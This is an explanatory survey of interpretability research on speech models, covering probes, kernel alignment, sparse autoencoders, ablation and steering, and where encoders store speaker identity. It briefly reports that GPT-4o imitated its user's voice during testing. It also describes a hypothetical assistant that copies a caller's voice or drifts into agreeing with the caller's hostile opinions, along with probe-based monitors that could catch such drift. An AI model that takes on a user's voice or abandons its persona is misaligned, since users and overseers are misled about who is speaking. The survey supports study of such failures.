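# Speaker identity, emotion and persona inside speech models: what interpretability research shows

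## What is inside a speech model, and how do researchers examine it?

A speech model is a neural network that takes recorded speech as input, produces speech as output, or does both. Voice assistants, dictation software and automatic telephone agents run on such models. A recording contains more information than a text of the same words. It also carries paralinguistic information, such as the speaker's emotion, age and accent and which words they stress, as well as the timbre and pitch by which people recognise each other. The network represents all of this as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer computes its vectors from the output of the layer before it.

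Interpretability researchers try to work out what those vectors contain and which parts affect the output. They took most of their tools from work on text models and have only recently applied them to speech. Speech adds a complication because a model that answers aloud takes in another person's voice and mood and has to produce its own voice and manner from the same vectors. The model can mix the two up, as GPT-4o did when it answered in an imitation of its user's voice during OpenAI's testing in 2024.

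### Voice, role and persona

Suppose a bank's telephone assistant has a low, even voice and a patient, formal manner, and a caller with a high, hoarse voice is furious about a fee. The assistant stays patient and formal and explains the fee correctly, but its own speech turns high and hoarse. It has kept its persona (the character it presents) but taken on the caller's voice (the way the speech sounds).

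Suppose a voice assistant keeps the same low, even voice throughout a call, but after five minutes it is snapping at the caller and agreeing that all banks are thieves. Its persona has changed even though its voice hasn't. Speaker-recognition software would detect the assistant copying the caller's voice, but not the caller's opinions. Someone reading a transcript would notice the copied opinions but couldn't detect a copied voice.

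Role is another separate property, and means which participant is speaking. An assistant can lose its role without any change of voice, for example by complaining about "my account" as though it were the caller.

PersonaPlex, a speech model from NVIDIA, takes voice and character as separate inputs. A short speech sample sets the voice, and a written prompt describes the character, for example an agent named Brody Murphy who works for a health insurer (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, *PersonaPlex*, 2026). The researchers call this description a "role", but a name, an employer and a manner are part of a persona. In the narrower sense of role, the model plays the agent rather than the customer in all their customer-service prompts.

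### One question through four designs

A man with a strong accent asks his phone, in a worried voice, "Is the last train still running?" How the phone's speech model handles the accent and the worry depends on its design.

The oldest design is a pipeline. One program detects speech, a recogniser transcribes the words, a text language model writes a reply and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Everything except the words is lost in the transcript. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, count this loss among the main faults of pipelines, along with a delay of typically several seconds. The synthesiser alone sets the model's voice, and it receives only text, so the user's voice cannot affect it. This makes a pipeline close to ideal for keeping the two voices apart, although the user's opinions still reach the language model through the words.

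Audio language models give the language model vectors instead of a transcript. In Qwen2-Audio or Ultravox, a speech encoder turns the spoken question into a sequence of vectors, a connecting network reshapes them to fit the language model, and the language model writes an answer. Information about the speaker's voice can last through all of these stages or fade at any of them. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, examined four such models. In three of them, emotion and intonation were still readable in the vectors that the language model receives. In the fourth, Phi-4-multimodal, intonation was still readable there, but emotion had faded before that stage when the wording gave no clue to it.

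Google's Gemma-4-12B has no speech encoder. It cuts the recording into 40-millisecond slices and projects each one directly into the language model, whose 48 layers do the remaining processing (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*). All these models answer in text, so they have no voice unless someone adds a speech synthesiser.

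A model with access to the sound does not necessarily use it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared Ultravox with a pipeline that combines the recogniser Whisper with the same language model Ultravox contains. When the two sorted news stories by topic, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When both were wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less closely with its matching pipeline, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that can be done from the words alone.

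A third design splits the model into a part that produces text, the Thinker, and a part that produces speech, the Talker. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) reduces it to three steps:

- h = E(x): the encoder E turns the recording x into a sequence h.
- t = Thinker(h): the Thinker turns h into the words of a reply.
- z = Talker(t): the Talker turns each text token into audio tokens, codes that each stand for part of a short slice of sound.

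In the design as described here, the Talker receives only text, so the man's voice does not reach it, but real systems pass on more information. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker in that model also receives features of the user's audio, partly so that translated speech can keep the original speaker's timbre. The same connection is there when the man is only asking about his train.

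The Talker also determines the voice these models speak in. In Qwen3-Omni, the Thinker and the Talker can have different system prompts, one for the style of the response and one for the style of the audio, so persona and voice can be controlled roughly separately. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Talker's prompt in the successor model can hold a written description of a voice or a coded sample of one, so the model can clone a voice that was not in its training data. The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small open model that reserves a single position in the Talker's input for a speaker embedding, a vector of 192 numbers summarising the voice.

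Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, is a full-duplex model, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. In each 80-millisecond step, an audio codec compresses the incoming sound into eight audio tokens, each one of 2,048 possible codes (*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, 2025). The codec's designers trained the first token to hold the content of the speech and the other seven to hold acoustic detail (*Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, 2025). Moshi handles 17 tokens per step: eight for the user's audio, eight for its own audio and one for the text of what it is saying.

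Moshi receives the user's voice almost whole and keeps it in context for minutes. During training, the network learns to predict both the user's audio and its own. In live use, the software discards the predictions for the user and substitutes the real sound. The network that produces Moshi's voice has therefore also been trained to produce other people's voices, and a token's position among the 17 at each time step marks it as the user's. Moshi does not mark speaking turns, but the pauses and overlaps in its generated conversations can be close to those in real telephone calls.

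Moshi's voice comes from its training, not from a prompt or embedding. Défossez and colleagues trained it on more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation in which Moshi's side always had one actor's voice, while the user's voice varied at random. PersonaPlex starts from Moshi's weights and makes the voice adjustable. Before a conversation, the software plays a voice sample into the model stream and fills the user stream with a steady 440-hertz tone.

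### Measuring whether two voices match

Speaker similarity puts a number on how alike two voices sound. A network trained to tell speakers apart turns each clip into a speaker embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Roy and colleagues compared the voice samples they gave PersonaPlex with the speech it produced, and the average score was 0.57. Moshi scored 0.10 on the same test and Google's Gemini scored 0.00. Those two have fixed voices and could not have followed the samples, so their scores mainly show what to expect from unrelated voices.

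Scores like these are more informative when compared with each other. Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic second speaker, then checked whether each later segment of Moshi's speech was closer to Moshi's own opening segment or to the other speaker's. They found that 98.7% were closer to Moshi's own. In the other 133 segments, Moshi may have picked up the other speaker's voice, or the measurement may have been wrong, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

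Turning a similarity score into a yes-or-no judgement requires a threshold, and any threshold can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose a system is tested on 100 pairs of clips from the same speaker and 100 pairs from different speakers. With the threshold at 0.50, it wrongly rejects 10 of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts 4 of the different-speaker pairs. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 might give 7 errors of each kind. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally common, would then be 7%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

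### Reading the vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors from one layer of a model while the model's weights stay fixed. For a vector h, it computes Wh + b, which gives one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. If the probe correctly identifies the speaker in clips that were not in its training data, the speaker's identity is readable at that layer.

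Rahul and colleagues ran one probe per property at each of 49 points in Gemma-4-12B, using 4,620 recorded sentences. For pitch, R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains. It rose from −0.02 at the input, which is no better than guessing the average, to 0.93 at layer 4, then fell to 0.24 by the last layer.

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that this risk led to control tasks with random labels. To check for it, Rahul and colleagues trained a second probe on shuffled labels at every layer, and its score for pitch stayed near −0.06. They also used different speakers for training and testing wherever they could. This is impossible for speaker identity, because a probe cannot identify a speaker who was absent from its training data. The speaker identity result therefore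 applies to a closed set of known speakers and provides little evidence about new ones.

Centred kernel alignment compares two whole layers, or two models, without any labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Researchers run the same n clips through both layers, put the vectors into tables X and Y with one row per clip, subtract each column's average and compute

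CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when clips that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. It ignores rotation and overall scale. Suppose a layer gives four clips the values 1, 1, −1, −1, with one speaker positive and the other negative. A layer with 3, 3, −3, −3 matches it perfectly and scores 1. A layer with 1, −1, 1, −1, which sorts the clips by mood instead, scores 0.

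The standard formula gives misleadingly high scores when the vectors are long and the clips few, which is common in speech work. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed that random, unrelated tables then score close to 1. By the paper's approximation, two unrelated layers of 3,840 numbers each, compared over 1,000 clips, would score about 0.79. A corrected version brings this down to about zero. Without that correction or a shuffled control, a high score is very weak evidence that two layers are similar.

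The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends with a matrix U that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers apply U early, to the vector h of a middle layer, after the model's usual rescaling:

scores = U · norm(h)

Billa applied the lens to Ultravox. Hardly any of the speaker's words showed up before layer 16. By layer 31, about a third of the top-scoring tokens appeared in the true transcript. They formed fragments like "the House of Commons in July" for a sentence that named the House of Commons and a date in April. The lens shows only what the vocabulary can express. It may pick up emotion, since "angry" is a word, but it could miss a particular person's timbre, which has no token, even where a probe detects it easily.

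A sparse autoencoder breaks a vector x into recognisable parts:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is a long list of feature strengths, σ sets all but a few of them to zero, and training makes the rebuilt vector x̂ as close to x as possible. For example, a vector might be rebuilt as 2.1 times a whispering feature plus 0.7 times a background-hum feature, plus other terms. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained such networks on the speech encoders HuBERT and Whisper. Each network had eight times as many features as the vector has numbers, with about 50 active at once. The researchers found features for laughter and whispering, among other things.

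Slightly more than half of the features reappeared when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, so a fair number of the rest may be accidents of one run. Erasing a single concept required removing 19 to 27% of the features. The researchers call this effective separation, though that is a lot of features for one concept.

### Changing the vectors

Ablation removes something from the vector and checks whether the output changes. To remove one direction u, a vector of length 1, researchers replace h with

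h′ = h − (h · u)u

and let the model carry on. With a sparse autoencoder they can set chosen features to zero instead. Either way they need a control, since damage of any kind may hurt a model. When Billa erased the directions that carry text from Ultravox, accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to zero. Erasing equally many random directions left it at 78.9%.

Steering adds something. In the version that Peng and Nuchged used, researchers average the vectors of clips that have a property, average those of clips that lack it, and add the difference:

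d = μ₊ − μ₋, h ← h + αd

The number α sets how strongly a direction is added. On one set of acted recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 37% of the angry clips as angry, and all of them when the anger direction was added at α = 2. At high enough strengths, though, the same method also changed the model's labels for some clips from the opposite class, so it biases the model's answers more than it improves recognition. A related method, activation patching, swaps in the vector from another real clip, which avoids artificial values.

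### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's vectors, and it is used if changing it inside the model changes the output. A property can be perfectly decodable without being used at all. For example, in a model with two-dimensional vectors, the first number might mark the speaker (1 for Anna, −1 for Ben) and the second the word (1 for "yes", −1 for "no"). If the output is twice the second number, with a positive result meaning "yes", a probe can read the speaker from the first number, but changing that number has no effect on the output.

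| Clip | Vector | Probe reads the first number | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, "yes" | (1, 1) | 1: Anna | 2: "yes" |
| Anna, "no" | (1, −1) | 1: Anna | −2: "no" |
| Ben, "yes" | (−1, 1) | −1: Ben | 2: "yes" |
| Ben, "no" | (−1, −1) | −1: Ben | −2: "no" |

The probe identifies the speaker correctly every time. Setting the first number to zero doesn't change the last column, and neither does steering with the difference of means, d = (2, 0), at any strength. The model therefore doesn't use the speaker information that the probe decodes.

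Real models are rarely so clean. Suppose the output is half the first number plus twice the second. Ben's "no" now gives −2.5 and Anna's gives −1.5. The speaker shifts the score, but every answer stays the same. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen2-Audio. Replacing part of the emotion information halfway through the model moved the scores measurably towards the new emotion but rarely changed the answer.

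The altered toy model also shows how steering can mislead. Adding d once to Ben's "no" changes the speaker to Anna but leaves the answer as "no". Adding it three times gives (5, −1) and an output of 0.5, which flips the answer to "yes", but no real clip produces that vector. Strong steering proves that a direction can change the output, but not how much the model relies on that direction in ordinary use. Peng and Nuchged make the same reservation about their own α.

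Ablation has the opposite weakness. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a study of how text models choose between "a" and "an", warns that a property may be spread over several directions. Removing one direction can then leave enough of the property for the model to behave as before.

Ultravox is again the closest real case to the toy model. Billa could read loudness from every layer tested (R² of at least 0.83) and pitch less well (at least 0.31). Erasing both at nine layers at once lowered accuracy only slightly, from 40.8% to 37.7% on emotions in dialogue from the series *Friends* and from 57.2% to 53.2% on sarcasm. Billa concludes that the model has this information but does not use it.

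That is probably right for natural speech, with some reservations. A sarcasm score of 57% on a yes-or-no task is already close to chance, so it could not fall much. The same erasure also lowered the score for judging the sentiment of sentences read by synthetic voices by almost 16 points, even though the words alone should be enough for that task. Billa suspects artefacts of the synthesis. Pitch and loudness are also only part of a voice, since people vary both all the time and remain recognisable.

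## Where does a speech encoder hold information about who is speaking?

A language model that receives speech through an encoder can use only the information the encoder keeps. The best-studied encoders are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Their developers trained them to fill in hidden stretches of speech, using recordings without transcripts or speaker names. A convolutional front end turns the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Then 12, 24 or 48 Transformer layers process these vectors, and each layer can combine information from anywhere in the recording. Researchers usually count the front end's output as layer 0.

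### The three-stage picture

For several years, the usual account was that early layers carry sound, middle layers carry the speaker and late layers carry only words. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this account to two studies. Chen and colleagues, who built WavLM, found that earlier layers were better for recognising speakers and later layers for transcription. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) found that phonetic information peaks in the middle layers and word identity peaks in later ones. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) describes a similar hierarchy and also cites Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2021), who used linear classifiers.

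Speaker identity is often detectable well before the middle layers of a speech encoder. In a master's thesis, *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans*, Elbanna (2023) probed each layer for the identity of 100 celebrities in interview recordings. Accuracy peaked at Transformer layer 4 of 24 in wav2vec 2.0, layer 7 of 48 in HuBERT and layer 3 of 24 in a related encoder, data2vec. On all 1,251 celebrities in the collection, HuBERT's best layer reached 89.7% accuracy, far above standard acoustic measurements. The final layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec did worse than a plain spectrogram.

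Pasad and colleagues found that the encoder's last layers become similar to the first ones again, as in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If the last layers recover information about the sound, they might also recover information about the speaker.

### Eleven encoders and six attributes

*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering eleven encoders from four families: two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 and three versions each of HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT. Six encoders have 12 layers, four have 24, and HuBERT-XLarge has 48.

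The probe for each layer was a small network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which makes it slightly more powerful than a linear probe. Its input was the layer's vectors averaged over the whole utterance. The tasks were to identify the speaker among 1,327 people, give their gender, classify pitch, tempo and energy as high, normal or low, and pick one of eight emotion labels. The recordings came from TextrolSpeech, a collection of more than 330 hours of English speech that combines audiobooks, read sentences and five sets of emotional speech.

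The researchers trained on 212,400 utterances, chose the best layer using another 23,603 and kept 200 for a final test. With 200 clips, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about five points, so the validation scores are more precise. The table gives the range of best-layer validation accuracies in each group, in per cent. The last column covers five networks that produce speaker embeddings.

| Attribute | 12-layer encoders | Their best layers | Larger encoders | Speaker-embedding networks |
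|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 76.8–84.3 | 0–3 | 95.2–98.7 | 98.0–98.4 |
| Gender | 98.8–99.1 | 3–4 | 99.1–99.4 | 99.4–99.7 |
| Pitch | 92.2–93.2 | 0–1 | 92.7–94.1 | 83.7–86.3 |
| Tempo | 84.8–87.6 | 8–11 | 85.7–87.7 | 67.5–68.7 |
| Energy | 67.4–72.0 | 0–4 | 67.1–73.4 | 64.6–67.4 |
| Emotion | 91.7–93.2 | 7–11 | 94.5–95.7 | 89.7–94.4 |

Pitch fits the older account well because it peaks in the first few layers of all eleven encoders. Tempo peaks much deeper, and in three of the larger encoders it peaks at the last layer. This makes sense because speaking rate only shows up over a long stretch of speech.

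For speaker identity, layer 0 was the best layer in five of the six smaller encoders, so no Transformer layer improved on the front end. Four of the five larger encoders peaked between layers 3 and 6, with WavLM-Large reaching 98.7% accuracy at layer 3. The fifth, wav2vec 2.0-Large, peaked at layer 19 of 24, with 96.0%. In several of the larger encoders, accuracy dropped at intermediate depths and then rose again. Chiu and colleagues say this recovery challenges the idea that the final layers hold only linguistic content.

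The emotion scores are less impressive than they look, because only 16% of the recordings are emotional and the rest are labelled "neutral". A probe that always answered "neutral" would be right about 84% of the time. A probe could also gain accuracy by recognising which set of recordings a clip came from, without detecting any emotion.

### Networks trained to recognise speakers

The five embedding networks in the table were trained on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity interviews. WavLM-Large matched them on speaker identity, although it was pretrained without speaker labels. The encoders did much better than the embedding networks on pitch and tempo. A similarity score based on embeddings from such networks would therefore probably detect a copied timbre more reliably than a copied speaking rate.

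*What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of two speaker networks and compares them with the speech encoders HuBERT and WavLM. The two speaker networks have the same design and were both trained on VoxCeleb2. One was trained with speaker labels. The other, called DINO, was trained without labels to give matching outputs for different excerpts of the same recording. The speaker networks have about 15 million parameters, compared with 94 to 315 million for the encoders.

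For each task, the researchers fed a small network a weighted sum of all the layers:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_L x_L

Training sets the weights w, so a large weight suggests that a layer was useful for the task. At identifying speakers, the network trained on names scored 98.5%, DINO 97.6%, WavLM-Large 92.9% and WavLM-Base 62.2%. At transcribing phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, the ranking reversed, with both speaker networks getting about 34% wrong and WavLM-Large 4.3%. Raw acoustic features gave a 97% error rate, so a network trained purely on speakers still holds a good deal of information about what they said.

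The order of the layers was also reversed. WavLM-Large used roughly its first 12 layers for speakers and later ones for phonemes and meaning, whereas the speaker networks relied most on their first block for phonemes. Which layers hold speaker information therefore depends on what the network learned to do.

Ashihara and colleagues also compared layers using a version of centred kernel alignment corrected for the bias described earlier. Layers 13 to 22 of WavLM-Large were not very similar to the layers near its input and output, or to any layer of the speaker networks. The researchers suggest that these layers hold partly linguistic information. If speaker information returns in later layers, that would fit what Chiu and colleagues saw, although the alignment score alone doesn't show what two layers share. WavLM-Base had no such separate group of layers when trained on 960 hours of data,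 but the same network trained on 94,000 hours had one around layer 11.

### Why the training task shapes the layers

HuBERT is trained by masked prediction. Its developers first sort short slices of sound into clusters, and the network then has to predict the cluster of each hidden slice (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026, *InsideSSL*). Elbanna suspects that this task pushes the final layers towards phonetic content and away from information about the speaker.

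WavLM is trained on the same task, but its developers mix noise or a second voice into the recording. The network must still predict the clusters of the original clean speech. To do that, it has to separate one voice from another, so information about the speaker is useful. This probably helps explain WavLM-Large's strong results.

Wav2vec 2.0 is trained on a contrastive task, in which it must pick the correct code for a hidden moment of audio from a set of decoys. The codes come from the network's own front end and stay fairly close to the sound. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that the model's last two layers become sensitive again to noise, pitch shifts and other changes in the recording, and they suggest that the fine-grained codes are the reason.

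If so, speaker information should return at the end of wav2vec 2.0, and in one test it did. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to identify audiobook speakers from single 20-millisecond vectors in the 12-layer version. Accuracy was 73% at layer 3, about 50% at layers 6 to 8 and 95% at layer 12, compared with 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker. This encoder is one of the small ones, so size can't fully explain the recovery that Chiu and colleagues reported.

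Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, using audiobooks from the same collection, found instead that speaker accuracy decreased in the deeper layers of the encoders they probed, including wav2vec 2.0. The difference may come from the probes. Near the end of wav2vec 2.0, almost all the variation in the vectors lies along a few directions. A probe trained step by step and stopped early could miss speaker information in the remaining directions, while the regression that Shen and colleagues tuned for each layer might find it. That is only a guess, but a claim about late layers can depend heavily on the choice of probe.

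Training on transcription has a clearer effect. Two people who read the same sentence should produce the same transcript, so the encoder doesn't need to preserve the differences between their voices. After wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned on transcription, speakers were harder to identify from its later layers, although accuracy stayed above the baseline. Herron and colleagues found that gender and age faded in the late layers of such models, while dialect and non-native speech, which affect how words sound, remained detectable. This matters for audio language models because many, including Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, take their encoder from Whisper, which was trained on transcripts from the start.

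Fine-tuning on speaker names has the opposite effect. Shen and colleagues predicted the encoder's vectors from known properties of the speech, such as the speaker, the phonemes and the local acoustics, then left out one property at a time and checked how much worse the prediction became. In the top layers of the speaker-tuned model, the prediction depended almost entirely on the speaker. In the original and transcription-tuned models, the speaker contributed less than either phonemes or acoustics, even though a probe had identified the speaker with 95% accuracy from the original model's last layer. A probe can therefore identify the speaker with high accuracy from a small part of the vector. The exact ranking of the properties may be unreliable, because a property described by more numbers tends to explain more.

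None of this establishes that the encoder uses the information. Pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, comes closer to testing this. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) describes a way to find individual neurons related to speakers. Protecting those neurons during pruning preserved significantly more speaker information.

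### Encoders and human listeners

Elbanna asked whether voices that lie close together inside an encoder also sound alike to people. In the experiment, 105 participants listened to 100 pairs of three-second clips and judged whether the same person had spoken both. To make the task hard, half the pairs came from one speaker but had HuBERT vectors that lay far apart, and half came from two speakers whose vectors lay close together. One clip in each pair had added noise so that listeners couldn't match the clips by background sound.

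Participants were right 78% of the time, and they were better at telling two people apart than at recognising that two voices belonged to the same person. HuBERT's distances poorly predicted which pairs they found difficult. Two of the four distance measures correlated weakly with human accuracy, and the correlation disappeared when Elbanna analysed same-speaker and different-speaker pairs separately. This is weak evidence of a mismatch between HuBERT's distances and human perception, because the selected pairs covered only a narrow range of distances.

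In a second experiment that didn't have this problem, Elbanna trained a probe on HuBERT vectors from 630 speakers and counted how often it confused each speaker with another. The distances between speakers did not predict the confusions either (a correlation of −0.02 for cosine distance). Classifiers trained to judge "same" or "different" from the vectors of two other encoders did better, and their performance correlated with that of the human listeners. An encoder's raw vectors contain the speaker's identity, but they are not speaker embeddings, because the distance between two of them is a bad measure of whether two clips share a voice.

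### How far to trust the probes

Almost all these probes, like the speaker probe on Gemma-4-12B, choose from a closed set of known speakers. Herron and colleagues showed that results from such a set can be misleading. Their probes named more than 1,000 speakers almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped sharply when the probes had to detect age, dialect and other group properties in new speakers. The probes had learned which individuals belonged to which group instead of what the groups sound like.

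To prevent this, the researchers compressed the vectors to five numbers and trained them so that they would not identify the speaker. Most group properties could still be detected in new people at better than chance, but none nearly as well as gender. The properties other than gender were weak in the earliest layers and grew stronger until just before the halfway point. This is the best evidence for a middle stage, but it concerns traits that many speakers share, not the identity of one person.

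Chiu and colleagues split their data by utterance, so the same people appear in training and validation. Their gender scores, for example, could come partly from recognising individuals. Ashihara and colleagues ran a verification test, which is less open to this problem because it compares two clips and needs no list of known people. WavLM-Large had an equal error rate of 2.8%, the same as DINO. This supports the claim that the encoder represents voices in general, but the test used all the layers together, so it doesn't show which layers hold the information.

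The recording channel is a harder problem. The microphone and room leave a constant trace on every clip, which a probe can use to identify the speaker. While choosing clips for the listening test, Elbanna found that HuBERT's vectors grouped speakers by the collection they came from. The grouping was obvious for two collections, each with its own recording conditions, but not for LibriSpeech, whose audiobook readers recorded in many different places.

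Many of the layer studies, including Shen's and Sadok's, also used LibriSpeech, where each reader has a different microphone, so a probe could use the shortcut of recognizing the microphone instead of the voice. The layer 0 peaks in Chiu's smaller encoders look suspicious for the same reason, because averaging short slices of sound over an utterance gives something close to its average spectrum, which reflects both the microphone and the voice. Celebrity interviews are a fairer test because the same person is recorded in different places. WavLM-Base scored 62% on those interviews and 82% on Chiu's recordings, which were mostly from studios and audiobooks, though the probes also differed.

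Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), cited by Herron and colleagues, found that in the encoder they studied, vectors for silent moments contained more speaker information than vectors for speech. Adding artificial silence to a clip also made the speaker easier to identify, which suggests that the network stores information about the voice in silent stretches and doesn't just pick up room noise there.

Averaging vectors over an utterance also changes what a probe measures. It cancels out the changing speech sounds and keeps what stays constant, which makes both the voice and the recording channel easier to detect. Herron and colleagues found that averages over one second detected speaker groups far better than single vectors did, and averages over the whole utterance did better still. Accuracies from Chiu's averaged vectors and Shen's single vectors are therefore not comparable, although the shapes of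 their curves may be.

Good speaker accuracy in a deep layer does not prove that training put the information there. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) probed single vectors for the identity of 40 speakers in six trained models and two with random weights. In the random models, speaker accuracy rose with depth. The researchers suspect that later layers take in more context and so end up averaging over the utterance.

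The late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec scored below the random networks, so training apparently made the speaker harder to identify from those layers. The cause may be fine-tuning on transcription rather than learning from unlabelled speech. Mohamed and colleagues label both models "base-960h", and Shen and colleagues use that label for a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on transcription. Mohamed's team may have used the same version, but the label could also just refer to the 960 hours of training data.

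The early peak holds up best under these checks. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) used wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. They averaged the vectors over single speech sounds instead of whole utterances. Speaker accuracy was highest around layers 2 to 4 and lower at layers 5 to 9, whatever the language. An untrained network whose accuracy rises with depth would not produce this pattern. The channel could still inflate the peak, since these were also read recordings, but the peak appeared at similar layers in Elbanna's interview data.

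The evidence that speaker information recovers in late layers is weaker. Gubian and colleagues saw this recovery only in some models, and their French model scored below the untrained network in its last two layers. Chiu and colleagues did not compare their results with an untrained network. Still, randomness alone would not explain why accuracy falls in the middle layers and then rises again, so the recovery is probably real in at least some encoders.

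Late layers carry information about the speaker as well as the words. Shen and colleagues could identify speakers from the top layers at well above the baseline rate even after the network was fine-tuned on transcription, which favors discarding information about the voice.

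## Can a speaker's identity be separated from the words and the accent?

Probes and interventions that target a speaker's identity work cleanly only if the model has directions or features for the speaker that carry little else. For example, an engineer might use a speaker-identity probe to trigger an alarm when a voice assistant starts to sound like its caller. If the probe's direction also encodes vowels or accent, the alarm may go off because the assistant said "see" instead of "saw". Similarly, an intervention that removes the caller's voice from a vector could also remove part of the words.

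Sound mixes a speaker's voice with the words. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a recording reveal the speaker, using speech and singing in three languages and a test with 45 listeners. Frequencies between 1 and 8 kHz and the spectral envelope, which is the pattern of strong and weak frequencies produced by the shape of the vocal tract, mattered most to the listeners. The envelope also distinguishes one vowel from another, so the network has to separate voice from words itself.

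### Speaker directions and phoneme directions

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) showed in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* that some networks separate a speaker's identity from the speech sounds. They studied three encoders trained to predict the next moments of a recording from the preceding ones. Using recordings of 40 audiobook readers, they averaged all the vectors from each reader to get one point per speaker, and all the vectors for each of 39 phonemes to get one point per phoneme. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points in each set differ most.

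Researchers compared each of the 20 main speaker directions in one encoder with the phoneme direction closest to it. The cosine between the two averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The square of the cosine is the fraction of variation that two directions share, so a cosine of 0.13 means they share less than 2%.

That result alone is weak evidence of separation, because random directions in this encoder's 512-dimensional space would be nearly perpendicular too, and the best match among 39 of them would average about 0.1. It is meaningful mainly because of the contrast with an untrained copy of the same encoder, in which Mohamed and colleagues found that the two strongest speaker directions were closely aligned with the two strongest phoneme directions.

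Mohamed's team also proposed cumulative residual variance, a single score for comparing networks. They remove the speaker directions one at a time, largest first, and record how much of the variation between phoneme averages remains after each step. They plot this against the share of speaker variation removed so far, and the score is the area under the curve. A score of 1 means removing the speaker directions leaves the phonemes intact. All six trained encoders scored high, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and two versions of WavLM. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, so the architecture may explain part of the effect there.

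Those tests used only English. Gubian and colleagues got the same result with wav2vec 2.0 models trained on French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, even when they tested a model on a language it was not trained on. Lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in Mandarin or Thai, separated from the speaker a little less cleanly, which is unsurprising because pitch also varies from person to person.

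Liu's team suggested that speaker and phoneme are separated because they vary independently. Anyone can say any phoneme, and a network that predicts speech well may represent independent things along separate directions. Gubian and colleagues found some support for this in tonal languages. Certain tones tend to occur with certain phonemes, most strongly in Thai and least in Mandarin, and the overlap between tone and phoneme directions followed the same order, though three languages are far too few to settle the question. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for neighbouring speech sounds and suggests that separate subspaces may be a general principle.

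### Removing the speaker

If the directions are nearly perpendicular, ablation should remove the speaker's identity and leave the words intact. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing all 40 speaker directions from the vectors of the same 40 readers. The speaker probe's error rate rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, compared with 97.5% for random guessing. The phoneme probe's error rate rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%.

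Speaker identity was harder to remove for new speakers. When the researchers removed directions taken from 251 other readers, the speaker probe's error rate rose to only 65.5%, so it still identified the right speaker about a third of the time. Removing more than about 50 directions made little further difference. Evidently, most people share some speaker directions, but the rest are specific to the people in the sample. This weaker result is the relevant one for a monitor, because an assistant talks to new callers all day.

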